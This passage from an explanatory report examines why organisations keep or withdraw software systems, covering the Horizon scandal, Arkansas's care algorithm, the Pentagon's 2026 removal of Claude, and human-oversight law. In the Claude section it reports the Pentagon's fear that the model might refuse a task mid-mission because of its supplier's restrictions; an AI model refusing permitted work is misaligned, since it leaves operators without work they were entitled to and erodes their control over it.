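His main example is a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. One team had built it and another wanted to extend it. The second team received the annotated code, long written discussions of the design, and personal advice. Its members were highly motivated, but several of their major proposals were patches that would have wrecked the design. The first team saw this instantly and showed them how to get the same result with features the documents already discussed at length. Other programmers later took over the new compiler without the first team's guidance. After about ten years, the original structure was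 still visible, but their additions had made it useless.

Naur calls a program dead when the team that holds its theory has broken up. A dead program can keep producing useful results, and its death becomes visible only when somebody asks for a change that nobody can make intelligently. Until then, managers have little reason to notice the loss.

Naur considers it "strictly impossible" to recover a program's theory from documents alone, and would rather let a new team start afresh. This claim is stronger than his evidence supports, since he relies on two cases that he had seen or heard about. AccComp's accountants recovered many of their old program's calculations from its forms and manual, although they also had the supplier's help and didn't need to modify the program. The compiler case does support the weaker claim that good documents may not stop capable newcomers from damaging a design.

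Newcomers can learn how a program works, and why, by working alongside people who already understand it, so a program can survive a change of supplier. Project Maven, for instance, continued after Google left and Palantir took a larger role. But without a handover, managers can only leave the program alone or replace it entirely, and leaving it alone is cheaper in the short term.

Naur was describing programs that people wrote line by line. A machine-learning model also contains thousands or billions of values that nobody chose individually, so even its builders may be unable to explain any particular value.

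### Connections that nobody recorded

*Technical debt* is programmers' term for the future work they create by building something quickly. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, a 2015 paper by Google engineers Sculley, Holt and colleagues, describes several forms of it that make machine-learning systems hard to change. One comes from *undeclared consumers*, which are other systems that use a model's output without its maintainers knowing.

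Suppose the screening office saves each report's score, from 0 to 100, in a shared file. A permits office that the designers never knew about starts reading the file and delays any applicant named in a report that scores above 70. Years later, the screening office retrains its model. The new model ranks the reports in the same order but gives none a score above 65. The analysts still receive the top 50 reports and notice no difference, but the permits office stops delaying anyone.

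Switching the system off could have the same effect if the permits office's software reads a missing score as zero. A manager who has found one such connection and suspects others has good reason to leave the system alone. Sculley and colleagues recommend access restrictions, which would have forced the permits office to ask before using the scores.

Users also adapt to a model's mistakes. If scores for handwritten letters run 10 points too high, another office may subtract 10. When the screening office fixes the fault, the other office's scores will be 10 points too low. Sculley and colleagues call a chain of such adjustments a *correction cascade*, and warn that improving any single part can eventually make the whole system worse.

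Replacing a model also means replacing much of the code around it. "Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems" estimates that a mature system may be at most 5% machine-learning code and at least 95% "glue code", which moves data in and out of a ready-made package. Leaving old code in place is also risky. The trading firm Knight Capital lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because obsolete experimental code behaved unexpectedly.

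These engineers wrote from experience and did not count how often each problem occurs. Their paper is good evidence that such connections make systems hard to change, but not that the connections are the main reason old systems survive.

Even connections that everyone knows about can delay a replacement for years. British police still check criminal records on the Police National Computer, which dates from 1974. The government began work on a replacement in 2016 and planned to finish by 2020. According to Clubic's *Le Royaume-Uni paie 9,5 millions de livres pour maintenir un système*, the new service already handles queries about people, vehicles and property, but the government is still paying to run both. It can't switch off the old computer until it has moved every user organisation and connected system, which it now expects to finish in late 2027 or early 2028. Rising costs and a change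 of plan also contributed to the delay.

### What it costs to leave

For the screening office, the purchase price of a new system may be a small part of the cost of switching.

| Component | What the office would pay for |
|---|---|
| Replacement | Buying or building the new system |
| Data | Extracting old reports and decisions and converting them to a new format |
| Connections | Finding the permits office and giving it another source |
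| Staff | Retraining the four analysts |
| Overlap | Running both systems while testing the new one |
| Lost capacity | Threats missed while the work is slower or has stopped |

Lost capacity is easy to overlook because it never appears on an invoice. The office finds nine genuine reports a day with its system and about two without it. If the change leaves it without a system for ten days, it will miss about 70 reports that it would otherwise have found. A perfect replacement would find one more a day than the old system did, and so would need 70 days just to make up the number. (It could not undo an attack that happened in the meantime.)

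Ownership affects most of these costs. If the supplier owns the code, another company may have no right to maintain it. If the supplier also keeps the data in its own format, the organisation may own all its records and still be unable to use them elsewhere. A good contract can prevent both problems, but the organisation has the most power to negotiate one before it depends on the supplier.

An established supplier may also face no competition to maintain an old system. Fujitsu, which maintains the Police National Computer, received £9.5 million to do so for the year from April 2026. Clubic reports that the ministry had asked whether other companies were interested and got no response.

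Let S be the switching cost, g the yearly gain from the new system and T the number of years the organisation expects to use it. Ignoring interest, switching is worthwhile if

g × T > S

If, for example, the cost of switching, S, is £300 million and the annual gain, g, is £40 million, the organisation must use the new system for more than seven and a half years before the gains exceed the cost. A director who expects to leave in four years will see only £160 million of gains, a little over half the cost.

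The answer also depends on whose costs go into g. Suppose the old system's errors cost members of the public another £60 million a year. Replacing it would then save a total of £100 million a year and pay for itself in three years. But the organisation itself would save only £40 million a year, and may reasonably decide from its own accounts to keep the old system.

### When courts presume that a computer works

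Until 2000, anyone who wanted to use a computer's records as evidence in a criminal trial in England and Wales had to show that the computer had been working properly, or that any fault had not affected the records. Parliament repealed this requirement, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, on the advice of the Law Commission, which reviews the law in England and Wales. Since then, courts have presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it was not.

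The presumption is rebuttable. If a defendant shows that the software may have been faulty, the burden shifts back to the side that relies on it, as the Ministry of Justice explains in *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025). But the defendant usually needs error logs or technical records that belong to someone else to show this.

One practical argument for the presumption is that nearly every prosecution now involves some computer evidence, and courts would slow down badly if a programmer had to vouch for each text message. Ministers from both main parties have used this argument, according to a speech in Parallel Parliament's *All 1 Baroness Kidron contributions to the Victims and Courts Bill 2024-26*.

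But, as with the screening office's flags, a system that is right nearly all the time can still be wrong in many of the cases that reach court. In a chain of 10,000 shops, for example, staff might steal money at 20 shops in one year, while a software fault makes money appear to be missing at another 20. The software reports a false shortfall at only 0.2% of shops, yet half of the 40 shortfalls are false. A jury that hears the software is generally reliable therefore learns very little about whether the defendant stole money.

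### How Horizon's figures became evidence

Sub-postmasters were self-employed people who ran local Post Office branches. From 1999 they had to keep their accounts on Horizon, a system that Fujitsu supplied. Horizon calculated how much cash and stock a branch should have. If the sub-postmaster counted less, the Post Office expected them to repay the shortfall. A fault that recorded a £1,000 deposit twice would make the branch look £1,000 short, although no money was missing.

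The Post Office also prosecuted people itself. It used the shortfall first as a reason to suspect someone and then as evidence that the person had stolen money or falsified accounts. Lloyd's *Post Office scandal* reports that around 1,000 people were wrongfully prosecuted because of Horizon. Some went to prison or lost everything they had, and some took their own lives. Many others used their savings to cover money that had never been missing.

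A sub-postmaster could count the cash and print the branch's records, but could not examine the Horizon software or Fujitsu's list of known faults. The Post Office could ask Fujitsu for more detailed records, but relied on Fujitsu to interpret them. Fujitsu's engineers could examine the system. They could also alter branch accounts remotely, which the Post Office denied for years. In December 2019 the High Court confirmed this access and found that bugs in Horizon could cause false shortfalls.

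The people who needed to prove a fault in the system had little access to evidence of one. Post Office Scandal's *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers* cites the cases of Seema Misra and Lee Castleton. Misra went to prison in 2010, while pregnant, after a jury convicted her of stealing £74,000. Castleton, who represented himself, had lost a civil case in 2007. The judge held that because Castleton had signed the branch's accounts, he had to show that they were wrong.

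His case suggests the presumption was not the only cause of the injustice. The same site says that, as far as its author knows, nobody ever quoted the presumption in a case against a sub-postmaster. A rule can affect a trial without anyone mentioning it, because prosecutors who know courts will accept a computer's figures don't have to prepare evidence that the computer works. Even under section 69, though, the Post Office might have satisfied the court with a reassuring statement from Fujitsu. Sub-postmasters also needed access to the fault records and a fair chance to dispute a debt before it led to a criminal charge.

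The public inquiry, led by the retired judge Sir Wyn Williams, has published the first of six volumes, which is mainly about compensation and the harm to victims. It concluded that the Post Office's leaders ought to have realised that Horizon had faults. Instead, they "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate" when they took sub-postmasters to court, according to *Post Office bosses ‘maintained fiction’ Horizon was accurate, inquiry concludes* (Payne, 2025). Williams wrote in July, in *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams* (2026), that the other five volumes, which will trace events from Horizon's beginnings, were still "some months away", so the inquiry has yet to publish its full findings on who knew about the faults, and when.

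### Attempts to change the presumption

In January 2025, the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on the presumption. It suggested that any reform should cover output that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts, but not material that a device only records, such as texts and photographs. This line is hard to draw. The Ministry put breathalyser readings in the second group, although a breathalyser also calculates its result from a sensor.

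In February 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, proposed bringing back section 69. According to Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), she argued that the presumption had in effect reversed the burden of proof in some cases. She withdrew the proposal and returned in March with a narrower one. It would have let courts accept computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody could reasonably challenge it, or if the court was satisfied that it was reliable.

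This version largely answers the objection about delay, because most computer evidence would go unchallenged. Lord Arbuthnot, a long-standing supporter of the sub-postmasters, also cited a letter in which the minister described stricter rules abroad. In Germany, for example, systems must pass formal tests before courts can rely on their output. Arbuthnot observed that criminal justice in these countries had "not ground to a halt", but the letter describes the rules only briefly and doesn't show how much they cost or how many errors they catch.

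Chakrabarti withdrew this amendment too. Parallel Parliament records that Arbuthnot expected the government to change the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how courts run cases, instead of passing a new law. Lord Beamish was less hopeful, and said in the same debate that the government's consultation had ended up in the "too hard to deal with" category. The presumption was still in force more than six years after the High Court exposed Horizon's faults.

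### Why the Post Office still uses Horizon

The Post Office has continued to use versions of Horizon and recently extended Fujitsu's contract to the end of March 2027, according to LBC's *Fujitsu allowed to bid for Government contracts despite Horizon fallout*. LBC gives no reason for the extension, but the most plausible one is that branches need a working till system every day and the replacement isn't ready.

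In June 2026 the Post Office delayed signing the contract for its new till software for the third time, as Computer Weekly's *Post Office delays signing Horizon replacement for third time* (2026) reports. The supplier, OneView Commerce (2026), announced in August that it had signed the contract, which is worth £141 million before tax. OneView will introduce the software in phases, but the parties were still working out detailed plans and timelines at the time of the announcement.

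The consulting firm Accenture is to take over the running of the Post Office's Horizon system from Fujitsu, which has earned more than £2.5 billion from it. Computer Weekly puts Accenture's contract, which covers running Horizon and developing its back end, at £322.8 million. It puts OneView's contract for new tills at £169.2 million, which is OneView's own figure plus 20% tax. The Post Office has therefore committed almost twice as much to Accenture's contract as to OneView's. It is also likely to keep using Horizon after Fujitsu hands it over.

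Fujitsu has been there to maintain Horizon, so lost understanding does not explain why the system has lasted until now. But that understanding could be lost when Accenture takes over. If Naur is right, receiving the files will not be enough, and Accenture's engineers need to spend time fixing faults alongside Fujitsu's before the contract ends.

There is less public evidence about undeclared consumers. The Post Office's prosecutors used Horizon's figures for a purpose that required much stronger proof than balancing a till, but they were not undeclared consumers, because Fujitsu knew about this use and its staff gave evidence for the prosecution.

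Switching cost better explains the recent delay, but it can't excuse the earlier years. By the end of September 2026, victims had received more than £1.7 billion in compensation, about twelve times the price of the new till software before tax. The sub-postmasters bore the harm first, and the government has since funded the compensation. Fujitsu has not yet paid them any directly. For most of the time Horizon has been in use, then, the cost of its errors barely counted in the decision to keep it, and the Post Office even gained money from the shortfalls that sub-postmasters repaid.

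### The Arkansas home-care algorithm

In Arkansas, it took a lawsuit to establish how a system worked. The state pays for carers to help people with disabilities wash, eat and move about at home. Until 2016, a nurse assessed each person and used professional judgement to set their weekly hours. The state then began using an algorithm to set the hours. A nurse still asked the questions, but software used the answers to place each person in one of a fixed set of groups, each with its own number of hours.

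Many people lost hours of care. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, went from 56 hours a week to 32. The nurse who entered her answers could not explain or change the result.

Several groups each understood part of the system. University researchers designed the method for grouping people, a software company turned it into code, and state officials decided how many hours each group would get. Legal-aid lawyers questioned these people under oath in a case that became *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*, and discovered that the company had used a version that left out problems related to diabetes. The software also handled cerebral palsy incorrectly, which gave hundreds of people the wrong number of hours, usually too few.

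The people affected knew immediately that their hours had gone down, but they couldn't tell whether the cut came from a software error or from a strict policy that the software had applied correctly. To find out, they needed the code and someone who knew what it was supposed to do.

In 2018 a state judge struck down the rule behind the algorithm because officials had not given the public proper notice of it. The state tried to restore it with an emergency rule, and the judge blocked that as well. He ruled on procedure, so his decision does not show that the algorithm was less accurate than the nurses. Nurses had sometimes given similar people different hours, whereas the software treated identical answers identically. That consistency also meant that the diabetes error affected everyone it applied to.

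### Whether old systems stay because they are better

The simplest explanation for an old system's survival is that it works better than the alternatives. It has had years of corrections, and its users know its quirks. A replacement may look better only because nobody has found its faults yet. Older methods were not always good either. Before Horizon, some branches used a program called Capture. Lloyd notes that the advisory firm Kroll concluded in a 2024 report that Capture was probably faulty too.

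Both explanations predict that the system will stay, so its persistence can't by itself show which is right. They differ on what happens when an organisation tests an alternative or gets an easy chance to leave.

| Evidence | If the system is better | If other things hold it in place |
|---|---|---|
| Both systems run on the same cases, and someone checks the results independently | The old system makes fewer serious errors | The new system does at least as well |
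| New offices choose freely | They choose the old system | They choose another, while existing users stay |
| Leaving becomes much cheaper | Users stay | Users leave |

A direct comparison of systems is stronger evidence than the choices of new offices, which may pick a worse system because their neighbours use it. The comparison also has to count errors that harm outsiders. If the Post Office had judged Horizon only by the speed of customer service or the money recovered from sub-postmasters, the system could have looked like a success.

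Both explanations can be partly true. Horizon may well have been better than paper for selling stamps and much worse than a careful investigator at identifying thieves. The Post Office could have kept it for sales and stopped using it to identify thieves long before it had a replacement.

The Post Office's choice of new software shows that it no longer thinks Horizon is the best till system available, so it now keeps Horizon mostly because of switching costs. During the phased introduction, it could also make the missing comparison by running both systems on the same transactions in the first few branches while an independent auditor counts the cash. If Horizon reported a shortfall that neither the auditor nor the new software could find, the sub-postmaster would have evidence to dispute it, which sub-postmasters have usually lacked.

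## What happens when the system is withdrawn

Withdrawing a system is the most direct test of dependence, because the organisation finds out whether it can still do the work. The Post Office has been able to put off replacing Horizon for years, but in 2026 the US military had about six months to stop using Claude, a large language model made by Anthropic. Analysts and planners had been using it on classified networks, including inside Maven.

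### Why the military had only one such model

In late 2024 Anthropic became the first AI company to pass the Pentagon's security reviews for classified work, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* Palantir hosted Anthropic's model, Claude, inside the secure networks. In summer 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each to adapt their models for military use, as Breaking Defense (2026) reports. But in February 2026 Claude was still the only *frontier* model (one of the most capable available) that staff could widely use on classified networks.

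One reason, according to a defence official in Defense One's *It would take the Pentagon months to replace Anthropic’s AI tools*, was that Claude was the easiest model to deploy on Amazon's cloud, which provides the largest part of the Pentagon's shared cloud service. Google ran its Gemini model on its own cloud, xAI had partnered with Oracle, and OpenAI worked mainly with Microsoft. Anthropic had also sent engineers to work alongside its customers. In *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’* (Ma, 2026), Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said Anthropic's rivals had pursued that kind of business less aggressively.

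The military may have ended up with Claude as its single source partly because Claude suited the cloud it already had, which has little to do with whether Claude gave better answers.

Claude's role was also limited. Lauren Kahn, who co-wrote the West Point study of automation bias, told Scientific American that the military used it more like a chatbot on top of other software. It could summarise intelligence but was not connected to anything that could fire a weapon.

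### The dispute over permitted uses

Anthropic barred the military from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, which can attack without a human approving the target. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told his department to include the phrase "any lawful use" in its AI contracts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises a later court opinion.

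That same month, US forces captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, and Anthropic asked Palantir whether the operation had used its AI. Anthropic called the question routine, but the Pentagon and Palantir saw it as a possible threat to their access. Michael told Hegseth that the software might refuse to work during the next operation. He later described a "whoa moment", when the Pentagon's leaders realised they were "so dependent on a software provider without another alternative".

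The Pentagon's argument was partly about democracy. Michael said Congress, the president and government agencies should make the rules, and a company should not add its own. According to Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026), he also said that federal law and Pentagon policy already barred mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. This was a weak assurance about autonomous weapons because, as Defense One notes, Congress had passed no limits on them, and the Pentagon can change its own policy. Michael also wanted weapons to have more autonomy in some cases. In WTOP's *Pentagon’s chief tech officer says he clashed with AI company Anthropic* (2026), he imagines having 90 seconds to respond to a Chinese hypersonic missile, too little time for a human operator to work out what to aim at.

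Anthropic's executives argued that no one could guarantee their models would perform safely in lethal systems that lacked meaningful human supervision. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, also said that in a few cases AI could "undermine, rather than defend, democratic values". The company said it accepted that the government makes military decisions and that it had never objected to any particular operation.

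Both sides worried about unpredictability. The Pentagon feared Claude would refuse a task in the middle of a mission, and Anthropic feared it would carry one out wrongly.

They also disagreed about how much Anthropic had forbidden. In a November television interview quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), Michael claimed that the company's terms ruled out "battlefield management applications" and weapons development. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, the court opinion supports Anthropic's narrower account, describing the company as having loosened its terms for national security work and kept only the bans on autonomous warfare and mass surveillance.

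The surveillance question may have been about specific kinds of data. An unnamed source told Axios, in *Pentagon blacklists Anthropic* (2026), that when Hegseth announced the blacklisting, Michael was still offering a deal that would have required Anthropic to allow the collection or analysis of Americans' locations, web browsing and purchased financial records.

Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, but gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out. On 3 March Hegseth declared Claude a supply chain risk, a label the government usually reserves for companies tied to foreign adversaries. Three days later the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered Claude removed within 180 days, by 2 September.

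### How long officials thought it would take

| Forecast in early 2026 | Who made it |
|---|---|
| Three months or more before classified networks had a comparable tool | Unnamed people familiar with the dispute |
| Twelve months or more to replace the capability | The same group |
| 12 to 18 months to certify a new system in place of an old one | Joe Saunders, head of the contractor RunSafe Security |
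| "Minimal" disruption | Michael |

The forecasts differ partly because they cover different parts of the process. A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that swapping one model for another was simple. But the new model first needs security approval, which is slow at the Pentagon. Kahn said that even installing Microsoft Office there takes months. Operators then have to change how they feed data into the model, work out how to share results with intelligence agencies that also used Claude, and check that the replacement does what they expect.

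The Pentagon also lacked a full list of what it had to replace. In February it was reportedly asking its commands how much they used Anthropic's tools. If other offices had started relying on Claude without telling anyone, as the permits office did with the screening office's scores, officials might not find out until their work stopped.

Michael was optimistic because of the other suppliers. The news site MeriTalk quotes him as saying that the department had deployed OpenAI's models "in the last few weeks" and that the workflows were "very similar".

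### How the removal went

Staff found the change harder than Michael had predicted. Military Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026) reported on 19 March that some were delaying the switch, and that others were preparing to return to Claude because they expected the two sides to settle. One official said that people who had used Claude to search large datasets were sometimes doing the work by hand in Microsoft Excel. Developers had lost Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which several people said the Pentagon had used widely.

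Excel was a slower fallback for those searches. The report doesn't show how much slower it was, or whether people made more mistakes with it. Its sources were mostly anonymous users and contractors who liked Claude, so it may overstate the difficulty.

The military also kept using Claude in the war with Iran after the order to remove it. One expert told Military Times that this was "the clearest signal" of how highly the Pentagon valued the tool. The continued use is weaker evidence of dependence, because the order allowed a phase-out and few commanders would choose to change software during a war if they could wait. Nobody tested whether the military could have done the work adequately without Claude.

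Michael made his remark about being "single-threaded on one vendor" in May, according to Defense One's *Pentagon will ‘never again’ rely on a single AI provider, official says* (2026). A month later, the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements on classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

On 10 September, eight days after the 180-day deadline, Michael told reporters that "about 90%" of the work had moved and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). If he was right, the removal took longer than ordered but less than the year or more some people had expected.

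Michael did not say whether his 90% counted applications, users or something else. Suppose Claude had ten uses, nine of them simple searches and the tenth a planning tool that half the staff relied on. Moving the nine searches would complete 90% of the list but leave half the staff waiting for a replacement. Michael also had a clear interest in showing that the removal had gone well.

### The court cases

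Anthropic challenged the Pentagon in two courts because Hegseth had acted under two laws. On 27 August Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, threw out one designation. The law behind it requires sabotage or subversion by "an adversary". National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that Lin did not think a company enforcing its contract in good faith fitted that description. She also found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly.

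On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, two to one. That designation rests on a second law, which covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. The majority held that Anthropic had manipulated Claude by training it not to perform certain tasks, and that its motive didn't matter. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought Congress had meant to stop threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not to cover an American company that openly built safety restrictions into its product.

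The case also depended on how much control a supplier keeps after delivery. The government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military's version of Claude once it was in use. But the majority found it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). By that reasoning, almost any supplier that trains and updates a model has the same kind of control, including the companies that replaced Anthropic. Unlike Anthropic, those companies agreed to the Pentagon's terms, although Scientific American reports that OpenAI added limits on surveillance to its agreement after a public backlash.

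On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant the request, because it had reversed panels that sided with the president in three major cases since 2018. As long as Claude might return, users have a reason to keep their old prompts and put off learning a new model thoroughly.

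### Whether Maven still uses Claude

In September Michael said that all of the Maven and Palantir work had "been transitioned months ago". But in October the BBC reported that Claude was still in use in Maven. When an interviewer asked him on 20 November whether the Pentagon used Claude at all, Michael ruled out only some uses, answering, "Not for sort of war activities, not for our supply chain activities".

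The accounts may conflict less than they seem to. Maven can run several models, and commands have their own versions, so most users could have switched while some had not. Some of Claude's work could also outlast the model. Two people told Military Times that Maven relied on prompts and workflows that developers had built with Claude Code, and a program written with Claude's help can keep running after Claude is gone.

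If Maven's logs record which model answered each request, they could show whether all the work has moved. Without the logs, it is reasonable to believe that most of it has, but Michael's word is not enough to establish that all of it has.

### Replacing a model and retraining its users

Engineers can install a new model long before its users know how to work with it. Over months of use, people learn which requests a model handles badly and which answers need a second look. Kahn expects a slightly higher risk of automation bias just after a switch, because people will keep checking for Claude's mistakes while the new model makes different ones. The heaviest users are the most exposed, because they built their workflows around Claude's strengths and weaknesses.

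Imagine a team that reads 100 summaries a day. The old model gets 10 wrong, and the team catches 8 of those because it knows where to look. The new model gets 8 wrong, but in unfamiliar ways, and the team catches 4.

| | Wrong summaries | Caught by the team | Mistakes that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model, experienced team | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| New model, first weeks | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| New model, experienced team | 8 | 6 | 2 |

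The better model at first doubles the number of mistakes that get through. Even after the team has learned how it behaves, the result is only as good as it was with the old model. Testing the two models without the team would have shown an improvement from the first day.

Public evidence about the military's users is mostly opinion. Michael said people on Maven liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster than either. In March, however, a contractor had complained that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. Both accounts could be right, since a model can be fast and inconsistent, and xAI may have improved Grok over the summer.

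Another official told Vincent that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes with Claude at home. The official blamed missing features in GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's unclassified AI service, which didn't let staff use the models inside their email or build agents, which are programs that carry out several steps by themselves. Claude would presumably have been slow there too, so the twelvefold difference probably overstates the loss from giving up Claude.

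A fair test would give both models the same past cases, with users equally practised with each, and have someone else check the answers. The Pentagon has published no such comparison, so it is unclear whether the change made military decisions better or worse.

### The platform grew while the model changed

The number of Maven users roughly doubled between January and September, and in July the Marine Corps made the platform compulsory for situation reports. The Pentagon therefore became more reliant on Maven while it was removing one of the platform's models.

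The platform probably made the model easier to replace. Maven's users kept the same map, data feeds and targeting workflow, so they only had to learn how the new model behaved. Palantir benefits because a dispute with one model supplier gives users less reason to leave Maven if Palantir can replace any supplier.

Losing Maven would be much harder than losing Claude, because the military would also lose the map, feeds and workflow, and Marine units would lose the required route for their reports. The removal of Claude tested only the military's dependence on a model. The test was also easy in some ways, because the military had months of notice and could keep the old model running while it prepared the new ones. A supplier's bankruptcy or a cyberattack might come without notice and leave the military without the old model while it prepared a replacement.

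Michael drew a lesson only about models. He told reporters in September that relying on a single model had been a mistake even apart from the dispute, because any model might fall behind its rivals.

### Why other organisations withdraw algorithms

The Pentagon withdrew Claude because of its supplier's conditions. Public bodies more often face complaints about what a system does to people. Johnson, Moharana and colleagues (2024), in *The Fall of an Algorithm*, studied 40 cases in which an organisation abandoned an algorithm because of actual or possible harm. They found six phases, which can repeat or overlap:

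1. Discovery: somebody notices a harm.
2. Diagnosis: people work out what is causing it.
3. Dissemination: they make it public.
4. Dialogue: critics and the organisation argue about what to do.
5. Decision: the organisation chooses to stop, or a court or legislature makes it stop.
6. Death: staff shut the system down.

Robodebt fits this pattern well, with almost three years of dialogue between dissemination and decision. When Claude was removed, by contrast, nobody had to discover a hidden harm, and the people who objected to the model had the power to stop using it. They went from argument to decision within weeks, then spent more than six months shutting it down.

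*Automating Public Services* (2022), a report by the Data Justice Lab at Cardiff University, examined 61 automated systems that public bodies in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had paused or cancelled. It found that several pressures usually worked together. Many agencies faced legal action, critical press coverage or protests, and agencies often had their own doubts about whether a system was effective. An agency may drop a system because it doesn't save the money or find the cases that officials hoped it would.

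Both studies have a selection problem much like the screening office's. They cover only systems that organisations withdrew, so they can't show how many harmful systems drew the same complaints but stayed in use. Even if many of the cases involved lawsuits, it wouldn't follow that most lawsuits succeed.

The replacement for a withdrawn system depends heavily on what the organisation has kept. In 2020 the pandemic stopped England's school-leaving exams, and the exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to adjust the grades that teachers proposed. It lowered nearly 40% of them. After days of protest, the government let students have the grades their teachers had proposed.

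| System | What led to its withdrawal | What took its place |
|---|---|---|
| Claude in the US military | Dispute over permitted uses | Models from rival companies |
| AccComp's accounting program | Management wanted a single platform | Spreadsheets, then partial automation |
| Ofqual's grading algorithm | Protests over lowered grades | Grades that teachers had already submitted |
| Robodebt's income averaging | Legal advice that averages could not prove a debt | Refunds and cancelled debts |

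Ofqual could change course in days because every school had already written down its own judgement of every student. Using those judgements sharply raised the share of top grades, because teachers had been more generous than past exam results would suggest, and universities had to find room for more students than they had planned for. AccComp had no comparable records and needed about two years to recover.

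## Human-in-the-loop requirements and what they achieve

An organisation that has doubts about an algorithm can keep using it and have a person check its output. EU law and Pentagon policy both require arrangements of this kind. Human review can correct some of a system's mistakes but not others, and reviewers often work in conditions that make even the correctable ones hard to catch.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

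The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on *high-risk* systems, which include many of those used in hiring, credit, welfare, policing and border control. *Article 14*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, applies to the providers that build them. Providers must design each system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

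- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it goes wrong
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all
- bring the system to a safe stop.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organisations that use the systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This duty sensibly falls on the employer, because only the employer can make it safe for staff to press an override button that the supplier has built.

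Both articles were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force six days earlier and postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that EU safety law already covers (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026).

The provision on automation bias requires only that overseers be able to "remain aware" that they may rely on the system too much. Being aware of this does not necessarily make them rely on it less. In a 2010 review, the psychologists Parasuraman and Manzey cited studies in which briefing people about the risk did not weaken the bias. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) adds that there is no clear standard yet for when oversight is "effective". An inspector could easily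 confirm that a training course and an override button exist without learning whether anyone catches mistakes.

Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. Nobody may act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. But EU or national law can exempt police, border, migration and asylum authorities, which have the most obvious use for such systems, if it considers the rule disproportionate.

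The Act doesn't apply to systems used only for military purposes, which leaves out Maven. If Martínez Garay is right that VioGén is not AI under the Act, these articles don't cover Spain's risk ratings either.

### The GDPR and the SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on the contract or consent exception must still let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

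An organisation might try to avoid rules on decisions made "solely" by automated means by having an employee approve every output. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice made this harder in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA supplied a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led to a refusal almost every time.

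Without this ruling, the applicant might have had nobody to ask for an explanation. The bank couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated, and SCHUFA would have had no duty to explain a decision it hadn't formally made. The ruling resembles Kupor's test for US agencies in that both depend on how people use an output rather than on who signs the decision. But the court gave no figure for "strongly". A lender that rejects 95% of low scorers is probably covered, while one that rejects 60% after reading each file may not be.

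The European Commission proposed loosening Article 22 in November 2025, in a separate bill from the one that postponed the AI Act's duties. Under the proposal, a company could treat a fully automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it.

### The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

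The directive does not define "appropriate". In 2018 the US government said at UN talks on such weapons that the right level varies with the weapon and the situation, and that judgement does not require manual control. A ship's captain might decide when to switch on a missile-defence system and what it may shoot at. The system could then pick out incoming missiles faster than any sailor could approve them, and the captain might still have exercised enough judgement.

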